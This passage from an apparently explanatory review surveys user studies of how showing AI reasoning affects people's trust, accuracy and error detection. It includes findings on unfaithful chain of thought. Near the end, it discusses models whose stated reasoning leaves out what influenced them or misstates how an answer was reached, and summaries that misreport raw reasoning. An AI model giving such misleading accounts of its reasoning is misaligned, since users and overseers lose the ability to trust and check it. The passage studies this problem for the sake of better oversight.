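| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Showing people the raw reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The summary slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about 4 points. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the dual explanation helps people tell right from wrong.

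"False trust" in the title means the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation (47%), compared with 42% for raw reasoning and 41% for the dual explanation.

Users accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the dual explanation, which would matter where wrong answers are harmful. But each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so the dual explanation's 7-point advantage over the bare answer is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The 15-point gain from raw reasoning is better supported, although each person made several judgements, so the judgements are not independent.

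Which display works best also depends on how often the AI is right. If $q$ is the share of its answers that are right, and people accept right and wrong answers at rates $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$, then

$$\text{share judged correctly} = q\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-q)(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

At $q = 0.5$, the value in the experiment, raw reasoning and the dual explanation tie at 60%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 74% for raw reasoning and 67% for the dual explanation. If it were right 20% of the time, the dual explanation would lead by 56% to 52%. These figures are only a guide, because real users would probably adjust as they learned how reliable the AI was. But they show why an experiment in which the AI fails half the time is weak evidence about the best display for a model that rarely fails.

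Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the raw reasoning and 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though the model that wrote those arguments had no part in finding the answer. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Reasoning that looks clear is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though users may have good reason to doubt an answer when the reasoning looks confused.

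When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 59% of the answers correctly with the raw reasoning and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the solution, they judged 64% correctly with the raw reasoning and 80% with the answer alone. The second comparison probably includes very few judgements, since the researchers chose problems that participants would find too hard.

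### When the user knows something the AI does not

A person may have information that an AI lacks, as when a doctor has examined a patient but the AI has seen only the notes. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on a simple version of this situation. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it.

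The missing rating, fit, mattered most in the formula that determined who should be hired. An extra point for fit multiplied the odds that a candidate should be hired by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. Participants made one decision alone and another after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned money for each correct one. They saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning, with both versions adapted from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extensive version gave three lines of argument for the same recommendation, and the brief one gave only the first.

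| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only the person knew the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When people had read an AI's reasoning, they sided with it more often, despite knowing that it lacked an important fact. "Crowds out" is still a strong description, because every group used its extra knowledge and became much more accurate. Seeing the reasoning reduced that gain in accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Part of the reduction may be because people who saw the reasoning started out more accurate. Chen and colleagues report that it modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was usually sensible.

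The brief and extensive versions had about the same effect, which suggests that a provider can't avoid the problem just by shortening the text. But both versions were tidier than most raw reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a long draft full of false starts.

### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

Reasoning might instead help people see where the AI went wrong. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six simple factual questions each, with the AI's answers and reasoning. Half of the reasoning contained a deliberate flaw. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California, then noted that it is on the Atlantic and correctly answered no. Like trace 2 in the ticket example, it reached the right answer through a false step.

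The researchers also ended some of the reasoning with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. They varied this sentence independently of the flaws, so it did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

| Version of the reasoning | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct | 94% |
| Flawed | 86% |
| With a confident sentence | 96% |
| With no such sentence | 91% |
| With a doubtful sentence | 84% |

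Changing the tone of one sentence made a 12-point difference, and a real mistake made an 8-point one. Participants did respond to the mistakes, but in a case like the Miami question, it would be wrong to reject the answer because of the flaw. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay or only when people clicked a button. Each of these groups had 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

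The layout of the reasoning may matter more. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 write solutions in six formats, then planted a single error in some of them. They asked 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, to find the step with the error. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct solution.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
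|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common answer among several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors. A provider that chose its display by asking users what they liked could therefore make mistakes harder to find.

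The differences in false alarms are less certain. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. If about half of those judgements concerned correct solutions, the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three false alarms. The gaps in locating errors are too large for a few judgements to explain, but the design may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could notice a mistake by comparing versions. Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the formats, so the figures do not all cover the same mix of tasks.

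### Why the results differ

Seeing the AI's reasoning raised people's trust in the logic experiment and their agreement with the AI in the hiring experiment, but it did not make people in either experiment reliably better at knowing when the AI was wrong. The exam experiment seems to be an exception, since raw reasoning improved people's judgements. A plausible explanation is that those participants had little other information to rely on. The people solving logic problems could reason for themselves, and the hiring managers had a rating that the AI lacked, so both groups had something useful to weigh against the AI's argument.

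Differences in the text probably matter too. The error-finding experiment used solutions that averaged about four steps, few enough to read closely. The logic experiment used long raw reasoning, and some participants complained that they couldn't read it all.

A small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), found a much larger benefit. It tested 20 volunteers on 12 questions about trust evaluation, which means judging how far one party should trust another. Explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because if the explanations were mostly right, people could have gained this much by following them without scrutiny. An experiment can show whether people catch wrong answers only if it includes a fair number of them.

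None of the experiments tested professionals working in their own field. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor, for example, might rely more on their own knowledge, or might find the AI more convincing because it uses the right medical terms. The exam results for people who already knew the solution are only weak evidence that reasoning can mislead well-informed people, because there were so few people in that group.

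Unlike the participants in these experiments, developers can change a system and run it again to test what its reasoning suggests. A small or negative effect on the public's judgements is therefore not evidence that developers gain little from seeing the reasoning.

The results are also hard to extend to agents. Someone overseeing an agent for several hours has to choose which parts of a long record to read and may have to step in before the agent does something irreversible. In all of these experiments, people judged one short problem at a time, and nothing happened if they took too long. None of the researchers compared accurate summaries with summaries that misreport the raw reasoning, although users of the leading commercial models may receive either.

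### Whether unfaithful reasoning counts as an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to presenting reasoning as an explanation unless someone has verified that it is faithful. They require an explanation to be sound, to have affected the answer, and to include everything relevant that affected it. Models often leave out what influenced them, so a chain of thought can contain only true statements and still fail the last requirement. Trace 4 is sound but doesn't meet either of the other two requirements.

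They give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a road sign. If the car's stated reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead, engineers may look for the fault in detection rather than classification. They also estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine.

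Readers also seem unable to tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning text affected a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning about school maths problems from two open models, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They then showed 80 university graduates four earlier sentences and asked which one, if deleted, would change the later sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Those with more education or more experience with AI did no better.

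This test is demanding, and it is partly about wording. In the paper's example, removing the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." changed the model's next statement from a fact about the length of a sprint to a remark about what to work out first. A reader could miss this connection and still follow the calculation. The result from Levy and colleagues is therefore good evidence that people can't reconstruct how a model produced its text, but not that they can't check what the text asserts.

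Barez and colleagues discuss the main objection to their view, which is that reasoning can be useful even if it is not how the model reached its answer. If a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it from textbook medicine, a doctor can still compare that justification with the patient's symptoms. They respond that such justifications may lead to too much trust when the stakes are high, and may hide a bias that only the real process would reveal. They still want people to use chain of thought to communicate, and object only to treating it as sufficient evidence of how a model decided.

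Users can find errors in reasoning even if it is unfaithful. In trace 2, 5 × 8 = 45 is wrong whether or not it influenced the answer, and a user who notices it has a good reason to check the total. People seem to want reasoning for this purpose. *When the Chain Breaks* includes a survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they sometimes or often review the reasoning. Many participants in the experiment by Sun and colleagues said they read it to check the AI's logic, and one liked being able to "see where the bad information was coming from". However, finding no error is much less informative, since a copied answer can come with flawless working.

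A provider could therefore present reasoning as something to check and avoid calling it an account of how the model thinks. Fernandes and colleagues also suggest removing phrases that make the text sound human and having users set out their own thinking before they see the model's. The hiring experiment suggests that the second measure may not be enough. Participants had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, but the reasoning still drew them towards that recommendation. They did not have to write down their reasons, though, and doing so might make people more willing to stick to their decisions.
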